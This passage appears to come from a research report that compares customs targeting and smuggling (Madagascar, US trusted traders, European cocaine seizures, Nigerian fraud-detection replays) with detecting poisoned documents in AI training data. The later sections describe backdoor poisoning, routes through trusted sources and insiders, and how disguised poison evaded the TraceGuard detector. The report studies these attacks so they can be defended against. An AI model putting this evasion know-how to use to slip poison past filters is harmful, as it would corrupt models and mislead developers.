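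The trial measured how inspectors behaved, so it cannot show deterrence or displacement among importers. Importers had filed their declarations before the software chose which ones would get comments. If the comments became routine, importers might declare more honestly or look for another way to evade customs. Business representatives told the team that switching to another port or to air freight usually costs too much, which would limit that form of displacement.

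### Choosing the inspector

An importer who cannot avoid inspection may still be able to choose the inspector. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, found signs of this at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Importers there file declarations through customs brokers. The customs software was supposed to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting, so a broker should not have been able to predict which inspector would get it.

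If declarations are assigned at random, an inspector who handles 8% of all declarations should also handle about 8% of each broker's. A typical broker filed 173 declarations in half a year, so that inspector should see about 14 of them. Seeing 40 would be suspicious. The researchers simulated the assignments thousands of times to measure how large a gap chance could produce. Between January 2015 and November 2017, 10.3% of declarations went to an inspector who was paired with that broker significantly more often than chance would predict.

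These declarations carried higher taxes and lower declared prices than others, yet inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The researchers estimate that without the favourable treatment, the declarations would have brought in 26% more tax and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher. They think brokers paid staff in the computer department, or the port manager, to send declarations to a chosen inspector, though they did not observe any bribes. Workload, familiarity between brokers and inspectors, and specialisation in certain goods did not explain the pattern.

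The inspectors most involved looked like good performers because the scheme steered valuable cargo to them. The suspicious declarations yielded $11,423 in tax on average, compared with $10,446 for all declarations, so a manager who ranked staff by tax collected per declaration might have rewarded these inspectors. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year.

In November 2017, after seeing early results, the head of customs gave GasyNet the job of assigning inspectors, which its software did at random. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but returned about four months later. Computer staff had found a way to switch off the message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration, which let them pick the inspector as before. GasyNet discovered this by comparing the declarations it had assigned with those that customs had cleared. Of 17,736 declarations, 1,275 had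 never reached it.

The researchers estimate that the scheme cost the port 2.6% of its revenue in this period, slightly less than the 3% before. Tax per declaration rose for only the first few months after the reform. Suspicious pairings stayed rare among the declarations that GasyNet did assign. Random assignment worked where it was used, but the corruption moved to declarations that were not randomly assigned.

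This looks like a few months of deterrence followed by displacement, but Chalendard and colleagues warn against firm causal claims. The study had no comparison port, and the agency had punished some inspectors and suspended the head of the computer department around the same time. Not every withheld declaration was corrupt, because switching off the message affected everything that brokers filed until someone switched it back on. The method also misses bribes that brokers pay to inspectors assigned by chance.

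Corruption can change form as well as route. *Displacing corruption* reports that after a tariff cut, bribes for evading duty fell by 60% but the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%, as officials shifted from helping firms cheat to extorting them. The government changed tariffs, not inspections, so this is only indirect evidence about targeting.

Insiders can also help smugglers by leaking information, without manipulating the assignment system. A World Bank presentation on the Madagascar reforms lists leaked information among the main corruption risks in customs. A smuggler who learns the targeting rules from an officer doesn't need the trial runs described earlier.

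### Incidents among trusted traders

CBP's trusted-trader scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, has almost 11,000 members, including importers, brokers and carriers. Members let CBP check their security practices in return for lower risk scores, and so fewer inspections. Smugglers who cannot pose as a member may still be able to hide goods in a real member's cargo.

In an audit published in January 2026, GAO counted 480 members, about 4%, that were involved in at least one security incident between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024. Of these, 320 had one incident and 160 had more. Members were involved in roughly 2,200 of the 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain, or about 1%. Nearly half of the members' incidents concerned drugs.

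Members' 1% share of incidents is not directly comparable with their share of US imports, which was more than 51% by value in fiscal 2023. Express delivery companies' shipments produced 81% of all incidents, often in small parcels that add little to the value of imports. Without express deliveries, members would account for at most about 5% of the remaining 41,000 incidents. That is a better comparison, but it still does not allow for how often officers inspected each group.

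For example, suppose that one shipment in 1,000 holds contraband, whether or not the company is a member. Officers examine a random 4% of ordinary shipments and 1% of members' shipments. For every million shipments of each kind, they would find contraband in 40 ordinary shipments and 10 members' shipments. Members would look four times safer only because officers examined their shipments a quarter as often.

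The audit gives no incident rate for non-members, so it cannot show whether membership reduces smuggling. It also cannot show whether membership deters smugglers or shifts them to other companies. That would require following companies before and after they joined and checking whether smugglers moved elsewhere.

CBP's count is also incomplete because it includes only incidents that headquarters staff identified, not those that field offices found or members reported. Staff typed the entries by hand, and 39% of the records did not describe the goods seized. Some incidents may appear more than once because several members were involved. Recorded incidents rose about fourfold in fiscal 2024, but CBP officials say this is because the programme began logging small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl. The increase is therefore not evidence that smugglers had begun to exploit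 the scheme.

Members involved in an incident may also be innocent. Air and sea carriers, for example, may have known nothing about the contraband because they carry other people's cargo. They are less than 1% of members but account for about 60% of the entries in the incident log.

CBP was slow to suspend members, though. Its guidance called for a full review after every incident, but staff carried out only 35 reviews in five years. One air carrier kept its membership after a shipment of prescription medicine was seized in September 2021, and it was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP readmitted it in April 2024, and it had another 76 incidents by the end of that September, including one on the day it returned.

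### Cocaine at European ports

Police in Europe worry about displacement on a larger scale. According to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная ловушка в войне Европы с кокаином* (2026), Jürgen Ebner, acting head of the EU police agency Europol, told the Financial Times that the fight against cocaine has a "waterbed effect", meaning that suppressing the problem in one place makes it grow in another.

Recent seizures are consistent with that view but do not establish it. Belgian customs found almost 2.4 tonnes of cocaine among bananas in a container at Antwerp on 24 September 2026, the port's third large seizure in four days. Crimesite's *Forse cocaïnevangsten in België en Spanje* (2026) reports that within days, Spanish police found more than 1.2 tonnes in a van in Huelva after following a fast boat in from the sea. The smugglers may have chosen a fast boat, which avoids container inspection, because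 ports had become riskier. But they may also have used that route for years, and the Antwerp seizures show that others were still using containers.

Smugglers can also keep using the same port and hide the drug better. In August 2026, officers at Antwerp found liquid cocaine in bottles of soap from Colombia, in a shipment of 450 boxes weighing 12 kilograms each. Police already had information about the container, according to The Brussels Times' *Customs seize massive shipment of liquid cocaine disguised as soap in Antwerp's port* (2026). A find that depends on a tip-off can't be used to estimate how many similar shipments got through.

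For the same reason, a fall in seizures is hard to interpret. If a hypothetical port's seizures fell from 100 tonnes to 50, three different changes could be responsible.

| What happened | Sent through this port | Sent through other ports | Share found here | Seized here |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 500 tonnes | 0 | 20% | 100 tonnes |
| Deterrence: smugglers send less | 250 tonnes | 0 | 20% | 50 tonnes |
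| Displacement: half moves elsewhere | 250 tonnes | 250 tonnes | 20% | 50 tonnes |
| Concealment: smugglers hide it better | 500 tonnes | 0 | 10% | 50 tonnes |

Seizures at other ports could help separate deterrence from displacement, but only if officers there search as thoroughly. Random inspections could reveal better concealment that works by making a container's paperwork look harmless. They would be less useful against liquid cocaine in soap bottles, because an officer might open the right container and still miss it. A study like Yang's would need records from several ports before and after one of them tightened its inspections. Corrupt officers or dock workers would complicate even that study, because they can make a heavily inspected port safe for a particular load.

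### Trusted sources, insiders and unwatched sites

Some developers might exempt text from reputable sources, such as reference works, code repositories or purchased datasets, from their checks for poison. This would save effort, but the exempt sources would resemble the Philippine export zones. Getting poison into such a source may take more work at first, for instance to build an account's reputation, and then little work for each additional document. If Yang's model applies, a stricter filter on ordinary web pages would discourage attackers with little to gain and push more determined ones towards the exempt sources.

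A trusted website can also resemble the air carriers in the US scheme, since strangers may write much of its text. Graf and colleagues' concern about automated comments applies here, because a comment can benefit from its host site's reputation. A developer could partly avoid this by scoring comments separately from articles and trusting new contributors less than established ones. The developer could also compare random baseline samples from trusted and less trusted sources to check whether the trusted ones deserve their status, at least for common problems such as spam.

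The closest counterpart to the Toamasina scheme would be an employee or contractor letting a batch of documents skip a filter. GasyNet's check would be easy to copy. Each filter would log an identifier for every document it processed, and a separate team would compare the logs with the final corpus. Any document in the corpus that was missing from a filter's log would need an explanation. The separation matters because someone who could edit both the corpus and the logs could hide that a document had skipped a filter. This check would catch documents that bypassed a filter, but not ones that an insider had rewritten to pass it.

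An attacker's shift to unwatched websites would be much harder to detect than the smugglers' shifts. Yang could see displacement because it involved almost 3% of imports from the nine countries. If an attacker moved 250 documents from one kind of website to another in a corpus of a billion, counting documents by source would not reveal it.

Developers could instead run the experiment on spam, which is common enough to count. They could apply a new filter to a random half of the site categories in their crawl, announce it, and measure spam in both halves over the following months. If spam fell in the filtered half, no change in the other half would suggest deterrence, and a matching rise there would suggest displacement. However, spammers want readers or search traffic and may not care whether a language model trains on their pages, so they might ignore a filter that a poisoner would work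 hard to avoid.

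## Controlled tests of customs targeting and inspectors

A field study can show what happened after a rule changed, but it seldom shows what a different rule would have done. For more control, researchers can run old import declarations through several targeting methods and count the frauds each would have caught. They can also plant known items among the ones inspectors check and count how many are found.

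### Replaying five years of Nigerian imports

A replay works only if the researchers know whether each shipment was illicit, including the shipments the method would have skipped. Few customs agencies can supply such records. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) compares 90 countries, about 60% of which physically inspect less than a tenth of imports.

In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used 1.9 million customs declarations from 2013 to 2017 from Nigeria, which inspected nearly all shipments. They trained a model mainly on the first four years and tested it on the last, when 2.24% of declarations were fraudulent. Fraud meant misstating a shipment's value, product type or country of origin to pay less duty. The data don't include goods that smugglers never declared.

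The DATE model first builds 100 decision trees, which sort declarations by combinations of conditions, such as a weight above 100 kilograms and a quantity above five. A neural network then learns how much each combination matters for a particular importer and product. Finally, the network estimates the probability of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would bring in. Ranking the 2017 declarations by probability of fraud gave these results.

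| Declarations inspected | Inspections that find fraud (yield) | Frauds found (recall) | Extra tax recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 93% | 41% | 45% |
| 2% | 81% | 72% | 67% |
| 5% | 39% | 86% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 89% |

Inspecting 1% of declarations could have found at most 45% of the frauds, because there were more than twice as many frauds as inspections. DATE's lift at that inspection rate was 41, far higher than any lift in the container records.

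Much of this came from having good labels (records of which past declarations were fraudulent). Ordinary decision trees trained on the same labels found 40% of the frauds at a 1% inspection rate, although they recovered only 25% of the tax. An anomaly detector, which learned what honest declarations look like and flagged unusual ones, found 2.5% of the frauds. Auditors of training data have few confirmed examples of real poison to learn from, so their results may be closer to the anomaly detector's.

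The results probably overstate how well DATE performs. Because of a technical fault, the data for fraudulent declarations contained officers' corrected values from after inspection instead of the values importers had declared, so the model could use information that nobody has before an inspection. The researchers tried rescaling the values as a check and planned a live trial. In March 2020, the World Customs Organization (WCO) helped launch a pilot to compare algorithmic analysis at one Nigerian port with traditional analysis at another. With only one port on each side, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other differences between the ports.

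### Learning only from what officers inspect

In the Nigerian replay, the model learned from declarations that officers had inspected regardless of risk. An agency that relies on a model loses this advantage, because it finds out whether a shipment was fraudulent only if the model selects it. Suppose a new importer understates the value of shoes and the model gives its shipments low scores. No officer inspects them, so no fraud is recorded, and the next version of the model has no data that would raise their scores. Officers may still find plenty of the older kinds of fraud, so the yield stays high despite the missed cases.

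Singh and colleagues tested how models perform with few labels by hiding most of the labels in about two million declarations. Existing models did reasonably well when they could learn from a random 30% or more, and much worse below that. They then linked declarations that shared an importer or product code, so that the model could also learn from uninspected ones. In the best case, this raised recall to 3.5 times that of the previous leading method. The experiment did not test the separate problem of skewed labels, because a random sample covers every kind of importer, while an agency's own labels come mostly from importers it already suspects.

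A small simulation shows how skewed labels can mislead a model permanently. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, consider an insurer deciding which claims to investigate. Each claim has two features, both scored from 0 to 1. The probability of fraud is

1/(1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

where x₁ and x₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Both weights are really 1, but the insurer starts with estimates of 2 and 1. It always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, and revises its estimates after each result.

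In the simulation, the insurer investigated only claims with both features at 1. These investigations show that the weights add up to 2, but not what each weight is. More investigations of the same kind cannot correct the insurer's initial belief that the first weight is larger by 1, so its estimates settle at 1.5 and 0.5. It therefore estimates the probability of fraud at 82% for claims with only the first feature and 62% for claims with only the second, when the true probability is 73% for both.

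Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted probability of fraud. The insurer still investigates suspicious claims most often, but every claim has some chance of being investigated. Across 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, this method recovered the true weights. The researchers call a selection strategy consistent if its estimates converge on the truth. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a strategy will be consistent if the investigated claims vary enough to separate the effects of the features.

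The paper also does not measure how much fraud the insurer would miss in the meantime, but its formula can be used to estimate this roughly. Of the claims that the insurer always chose under the first strategy, 88% are fraudulent. Under the randomised strategy, about 73% of investigated claims would be fraudulent, so the insurer would miss about one in six of the frauds it had been finding. The example also makes learning easier, because every claim in it has at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent. When fraud is rare, most randomly chosen claims are honest, so the insurer learns what fraud looks like much more slowly.

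### When random inspections paid for themselves

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested customs targeting on declarations from three unnamed African countries that had inspected nearly every shipment. In the test, the software received the outcome only for shipments it had selected.

Each replay began with one month of fully labelled declarations. The inspection rate then fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%. Every week, the software chose shipments to inspect, received the results and retrained. One version used DATE to choose all the inspections ("exploitation"). Another used DATE for 90% of inspections and chose the remaining 10% at random ("exploration"). The table shows the extra tax recovered near the end of the replay, as a share of the most that any method could have recovered with the same number of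 inspections.

| Country | Declarations | Period | DATE only | DATE with 10% random |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| M | 0.42 million | 2013–2016 | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million | 2013–2017 | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million | 2015–2019 | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Random inspections made little difference in countries M and N, but they kept the system from failing in country T, where trade was changing quickly. From 2017, a country that had supplied little of one product group became country T's main source of it.

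Both versions inspected about 411,000 shipments in country T. The DATE-only version repeatedly inspected the same 1,392 importers and found roughly 48,000 frauds, while the mixed version found about 115,000 (both counts are calculated by multiplying inspections by the fraud rate in each group). The 41,100 exploratory inspections accounted for only about 2,400 of the mixed version's frauds. They helped mainly by providing training data on importers and products that were new to the model.

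One importer filed 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017. Eight were fraudulent, but the software had selected none of the 59. An exploratory inspection then found $71 of unpaid tax on a $478 shipment. With that result in its training data, the model caught the same importer owing $774 in December and $2,387 the following April, while the version without exploration never caught this importer.

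When choosing exploratory shipments, favouring those the model was uncertain about helped only slightly. The best such method raised the share of tax recovered in country T from 56.7% to 57.7%.

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, looked for the best share of inspections to devote to exploration. They used ordinary decision trees in place of DATE and added country C, with 1.9 million declarations from 2016 to 2019. The inspection rate was 2% in country M and 10% in the others. The best share was 20% in C, 10% in T, and zero in M and N. The small gains in M and N in the earlier study may therefore depend on the model or the inspection rate.

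In country C, exploration reduced the yield at first and began to increase it only in 2018, when the pattern of trade shifted. In country T, targeting without exploration got worse until, in the last six months, it found no more fraud than random inspection would have. With 10% exploration, the yield in those months was more than four times as high.

An agency cannot know the best share in advance. The team's solution, ADAPT, adjusts the share using recent results and a measure of how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. In country T, ADAPT recovered about 44% of the attainable tax over the whole period, the same as the fixed share that turned out best. Where fraud was stable, ADAPT explored more than it needed to, and recovered 56% in country M and 71% in country N, compared with 62% and 74% for pure targeting.

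How much recall exploration loses at first depends on which inspections officers give up for it. In the DATE results for Nigeria, raising the inspection rate from 5% to 10% added less than 4 percentage points of recall. Officers who already inspect 10% of declarations could therefore replace the bottom tenth of their list with random inspections and lose less than one point. At an inspection rate of 1%, where nearly every inspection finds fraud, giving up a tenth of the list would lose 3 or 4 of the 41 points of recall. How long exploration takes to improve results also matters. In a replay of one year of synthetic declarations, Kim, Mai and colleagues found that 10% random exploration reduced the tax recovered from 30.3% of the maximum to 29.1%.

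All these replays are limited because importers in old records cannot react to a new targeting method. They filed their declarations expecting an inspection, and might have cheated more, or differently, if officers had let 90% of shipments through. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* partly addresses this with a simulator in which card fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection, though only in ways that researchers have programmed. In the simulator, a method that mixed exploration with targeting did better overall than commonly used fixed models, especially when fraud changed.

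Exploration worked in country T because roughly one exploratory inspection in 17 found a fraud for the model to learn from. Poisoned examples are much rarer in training data, so auditors who read at random would find too few to teach a detector almost anything about new kinds of poison.

### Why inspectors miss rare targets

The replays also treat each officer's verdict as correct. Experiments on visual search give reason to doubt those verdicts when inspectors rarely find anything. In the original experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for a target in a series of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, moving objects, road hazards, baggage X-rays,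 mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing it in radiologists and US airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* quotes miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those rates are not due to rarity alone, because real searches are also harder than laboratory ones.

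People seem to change their behaviour in at least two ways as targets become rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. They also become less willing to say that a target is present, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Someone reading web pages could similarly skim, or dismiss an odd sentence as a mistake.

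Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. This improved detection of rare targets but also increased false alarms. The improvement would often justify the extra false alarms for a developer who loses little by deleting harmless pages.

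Incentives may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

These results are relevant to s, the chance that a reader recognises a poisoned document, which earlier calculations often set at 80%. In the billion-document example, one in every 100,000 documents flagged by the strong rule is poisoned, which makes poisoned documents a thousand times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's 1% condition. People in that condition found 70% of the targets, but readers may not do as well after months without finding anything.

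An AI reviewer might avoid the problem. If a classifier scores each document separately, earlier documents don't affect the score. But a language model that reviews many documents in one session could still have the problem, because its earlier verdicts are part of its input. A long run of "harmless" verdicts could make the next "harmless" more likely. Developers could test for this by hiding the same poisoned documents in two sets, one in which half the documents are poisoned and one in which only one in 1,000 is, and comparing how many the model misses in each.

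### Planting known items to measure recall

Testers can use planted items to measure recall when real cases almost never turn up. In a covert test, somebody tries to carry an imitation weapon through a checkpoint whose staff don't know about the test. The 95% miss rate for baggage screeners almost certainly comes from planted items, since nobody can count the real weapons that screeners miss. X-ray software can also insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. This is easier to repeat, but it tests only the person looking at the screen, while a covert test can also reveal a faulty scanner or an alarm that officers ignore.

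Recall is simple to calculate because the testers know how many items they planted. If they add 300 poisoned documents to a corpus and the auditors find 240, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 84%. Measuring recall equally well on real poison would require about 300 real poisoned documents, identified by some independent method.

If the testers hand the planted documents directly to readers, they measure only s. Inserting the documents into the raw crawl tests the whole process, including extraction, filtering and reading. The testers also need a list of everything they planted so that they can delete it all before training, because a leftover document with a working trigger would be a real poisoned example.

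The recall estimate applies only to documents like the planted ones. Readers might spot 95% of documents that contain gibberish but only 10% of those that state a hidden rule in ordinary prose, as the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments did. If testers planted only gibberish, they would report 95% recall, and planting ten times as many documents would make that figure more precise but still misleading. Testers could report recall separately for each kind of attack and ask people who have not seen the filters to write some of the test documents.

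Planting documents also makes poison more common. If testers hide 300 poisoned documents among 10,000, about one in every 33 documents that readers see will be poisoned. Readers may then stay more alert than they would in a real audit, and the test will overstate their recall. Keeping the 300 planted documents to one in 1,000 would mean reading 300,000 documents, about two and a half years' work for one person.

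Some developers might plant documents all the time to keep readers more alert. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Wolfe's bursts of common targets improved detection, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images among mammograms did no better than having two people examine each one. If readers' time is limited, having a second person read the most suspicious documents may help as much as constant planting, as long as the two readers do not miss the same things.

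## Detection experiments with poison planted in training data

Researchers also test detection software by planting poisoned examples in a dataset and counting how many the software flags. Most of these experiments use images, image–caption pairs or small text collections for fine-tuning, and most contain far more poison than a web corpus with 250 poisoned documents.

### What detectors look for

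Many detectors start from a neural network's internal representation, a long list of numbers that the network computes for each input. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how differently the network processes the two inputs.

Methods dating from 2018 search these representations for clusters. A model with a backdoor gives the attacker's chosen answer to very different inputs because they share a trigger, so poisoned examples should lie close together, apart from the clean examples that lead to the same answer. These methods work only if poisoned and clean examples separate, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that does not separate from the clean data.

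When poison is very rare, a small random sample usually contains at most one poisoned example, so there is no cluster of poisoned examples to find. That one example may still have few close neighbours. A clean photograph of a dog has many other dogs nearby, but the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image may be clean images that do not resemble it much.

Repeated text is another signal. Poisoning requires many examples that train the same behavior, so these examples may share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to document collections that an AI system searches for answers. The method looks for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly affect the answer. It becomes less sensitive when attackers insert few documents, according to the paper.

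A fourth group of methods measures each example's influence on training. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, and poison has to push them somewhere that clean data does not. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient spreads over different directions, and reports a more even spread for poisoned examples. It tested this only in fine-tuning and leaves pretraining to future work. Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computing as training the same model on the corpus once.

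Khaddaj and colleagues define influence more directly. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature when the training data contains k examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the difference that one more example makes. Their detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To illustrate this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image dataset in which 1% of the images carried a trigger. The more poisoned images a model had trained on, the more strongly it gave the attacker's answer to other poisoned images, while its output on clean images did not change. No developer could train 100,000 large language models, and even for small image models the detector uses a cheaper approximation.

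Finally, a developer can ask an AI model to judge each example. VDC, a filter from 2024, uses models that process both images and text to check whether an image matches its text. Such a judge does not need to compare poisoned examples with each other, so in principle it could catch a single poisoned document in a billion. However, it has little evidence to use when each example is plausible by itself.

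Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no signal can work against every attack. They found that a model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection that nobody had tampered with, labeled a picture of a fish "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball was added to it. The ball worked as a trigger even though it was an ordinary feature of the data. A detector cannot tell poison from natural patterns without some assumption about how they differ, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption.

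### Isolated examples among 2.3 million pairs

The experiment closest to the scale of a web corpus used sparse neighbourhoods to detect poison. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar representations. They used 2.3 million image–caption pairs from a public web dataset. Poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, was enough for the simplest trigger to work every time. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number, 250 documents.

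The team first trained a model on the poisoned dataset. It then drew random batches of 2,048 pairs and, for each image q, measured the distance d(q) to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch. The best-performing scores compared this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours o. The simplest version is

score(q) = average of d(q)/d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours

If an image is 60 units from its 16th-nearest neighbour, and its neighbours are each 30 units from theirs, the score is 2. An image in a region of even density scores about 1.

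Unlike random inspection, this method works better when poisoned examples are rarer. When one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image has about an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch. When one pair in ten is poisoned, a batch contains about 200 poisoned images, which become one another's neighbours. At that higher rate, the chance that a poisoned image outscored a clean one fell from nearly 100% to 63%. Comparing each image with 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored it.

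The table shows how many clean pairs the detector flagged when the team set its threshold to catch 95% of the poison. The columns are for two image networks, the older ResNet-50 and a newer vision transformer.

| Type of poison | Clean pairs flagged, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs flagged, vision transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simplest trigger | 0.25% | 23% |
| Several triggers with different targets | 4.4% | 56% |
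| Captions that match their pictures | 11% | 79% |

In the best case, the detector would flag about 5,750 clean pairs and 220 poisoned ones, so one flagged pair in 27 would be poisoned. That is a lift of about 370, much higher than any in the customs results. In the worst case, the lift is barely above 1. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for the search and then training any other model on the cleaned data.

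Filtering out the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining reduced the trigger's success rate to less than 1% for seven of nine attacks. For the other two, the rate fell from 79% to 10% and from 75% to 15%. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed, partly because many of the deleted pairs were useless, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available. The search also revealed an unplanned backdoor in the public dataset, which the next section describes.

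Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Two older detectors took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware. The 15 minutes do not include training the first model, which a developer has to do on the suspicious data before cleaning it. That training took about 100 processor-hours, compared with about one for the scoring.

The results held up on a larger dataset for most triggers and were somewhat weaker on another. Huang and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who controlled the training and used it to lower the poisoned images' scores, but detection became slightly easier. They argue that an attacker cannot prepare for every random batch the defender might draw.

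Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later got much worse results with the same detector in *TraceGuard*. It found an average of only 7% of the poison across 19 attacks, and 5% in a backdoor attack from the same earlier research that Huang and colleagues had followed. Li and colleagues used a smaller sample of the data and their own set-up, which may explain some of the gap. Developers would be unwise to rely on a detector's published accuracy without testing it on their own corpus.

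### How TraceGuard combines several signals

TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, also works on pairs of images and text. They began by asking what poison cannot hide without ceasing to work. A small number of poisoned examples must together push the model towards one behaviour, against a much larger amount of clean data. As an approximation, they write the attack's effect as

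ε × Σ I(z)

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, z is a pattern that some of the poisoned examples share, and I(z) is the combined push of those examples. I(z) grows with the number of poisoned examples that share the pattern and with how closely their gradients agree. If ε is smaller, the combined push has to be larger. Li and colleagues therefore expect successful poison to leave traces in the relationships between examples, even if each example looks ordinary.

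TraceGuard measures these relationships with ready-made image and text models, so the developer does not have to train on the suspicious data first. It calculates six features for each example.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How well the example's text matches the text of the 10 most similar images |
| Text-to-image support | How well its image matches the images of the 10 most similar texts |
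| Neighbour disagreement | Whether following image neighbours and then text neighbours leads somewhere different from the reverse order |
| Support gap | How much more alike the neighbours are in one medium than in the other |
| Text frequency | How often the most common phrase in its text appears in the corpus |
| Erasure gain | How much better its text fits similar images after the software deletes one phrase |

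An ordinary, harmless error can look suspicious on several features. For example, a photograph of a bicycle might have a caption about a red banana. The image-to-text support is low because the most similar photographs have captions about bicycles, and the erasure gain is high because deleting "banana" makes the caption fit better.

TraceGuard ranks all the examples by these features, using five rankings that combine them in different ways. It counts how many of the five place an example in their top tenth. Next, it considers starting sets that contain from 1% to 70% of the corpus. For each set, it subtracts the average count outside from the average count inside, which gives a contrast c. If p is the set's share of the corpus, the software chooses the set with the largest value of

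p × (c − 2)

The contrast must be at least 1. With invented counts, the calculation looks like this.

| Share of corpus in set | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.34 | 3.26 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.050 |

Here TraceGuard would start with the top 10%. It then looks for phrases common in this set but rare in the corpus, and gathers every example that contains one. If it finds no such phrases, it checks whether a small group of examples at the top of a ranking has far more extreme feature values than the rest. It removes the alternative set with the greatest contrast, or the starting set if no alternative qualifies.

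The second step can greatly change the result. For one attack, the starting set held 5% of the poison and 20% of the clean examples, while the final set held all of the poison and 4% of the clean examples.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on the 19 attacks.

| Filter | Average share of poison removed | Average share of clean examples removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
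| VDC, which uses AI judgement | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore, which checks whether image and text match | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| The detector of Huang and colleagues | 7.4% | 3.8% |

TraceGuard removed at least 90% of the poison in every attack. The other filters were much less consistent. VDC removed 99% of the poison in one attack and none in another.

At its average rates, TraceGuard would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of one billion, along with about 54 million clean ones. This is an extrapolation, since those rates come from corpora of at most 592,000 examples with far more poison.

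Removing most of the poison usually stopped the attack. After training on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks and at most 10% for 17. But in one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison and the attack still worked 94% of the time, about as often as before filtering. In a separate run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to under 2%. The missed examples were enough to teach the behaviour, as the earlier calculations suggested they could be.

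### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also varied the share of poison in the data. For one attack, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four rates they tested between zero and 5%, although it removed 10% of each corpus, so deleting a random 10% would have done better. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found all of the same attack's poison when it made up about 0.3% of the data (calculated from how much of the corpus TraceGuard removed). Success therefore seems to depend on which examples surround the poison as well as on how much poison there is.

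TraceGuard's design may not suit very rare poison. Its smallest possible starting set is 1% of the corpus, which is 10 million documents in a corpus of a billion. Even if that set included all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up only one in 40,000. The clean documents would determine the contrast, and therefore how much TraceGuard removes. TraceGuard also examines a phrase further only if it covers a substantial part of the starting set, which a phrase from 250 documents would not. It could then find the poison only if a ranking placed it at the very top by a wide margin.

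To test evasion, Li and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and the chance to disguise the poison in three of the attacks. In two of them, every disguise that made the poison harder to detect also made the attack too weak to matter, as the team's theory predicts. In one test, the share of poison that TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%.

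The third attack did not follow the theory. One disguise reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 13%, and the disguised attack was at least as strong as the original. After filtering, the disguised attack worked 16% of the time, compared with under 2% for the undisguised version. These averages come from three training runs each, and some results varied widely between runs. Even so, the test shows an attacker can sometimes hide from TraceGuard without weakening the attack.

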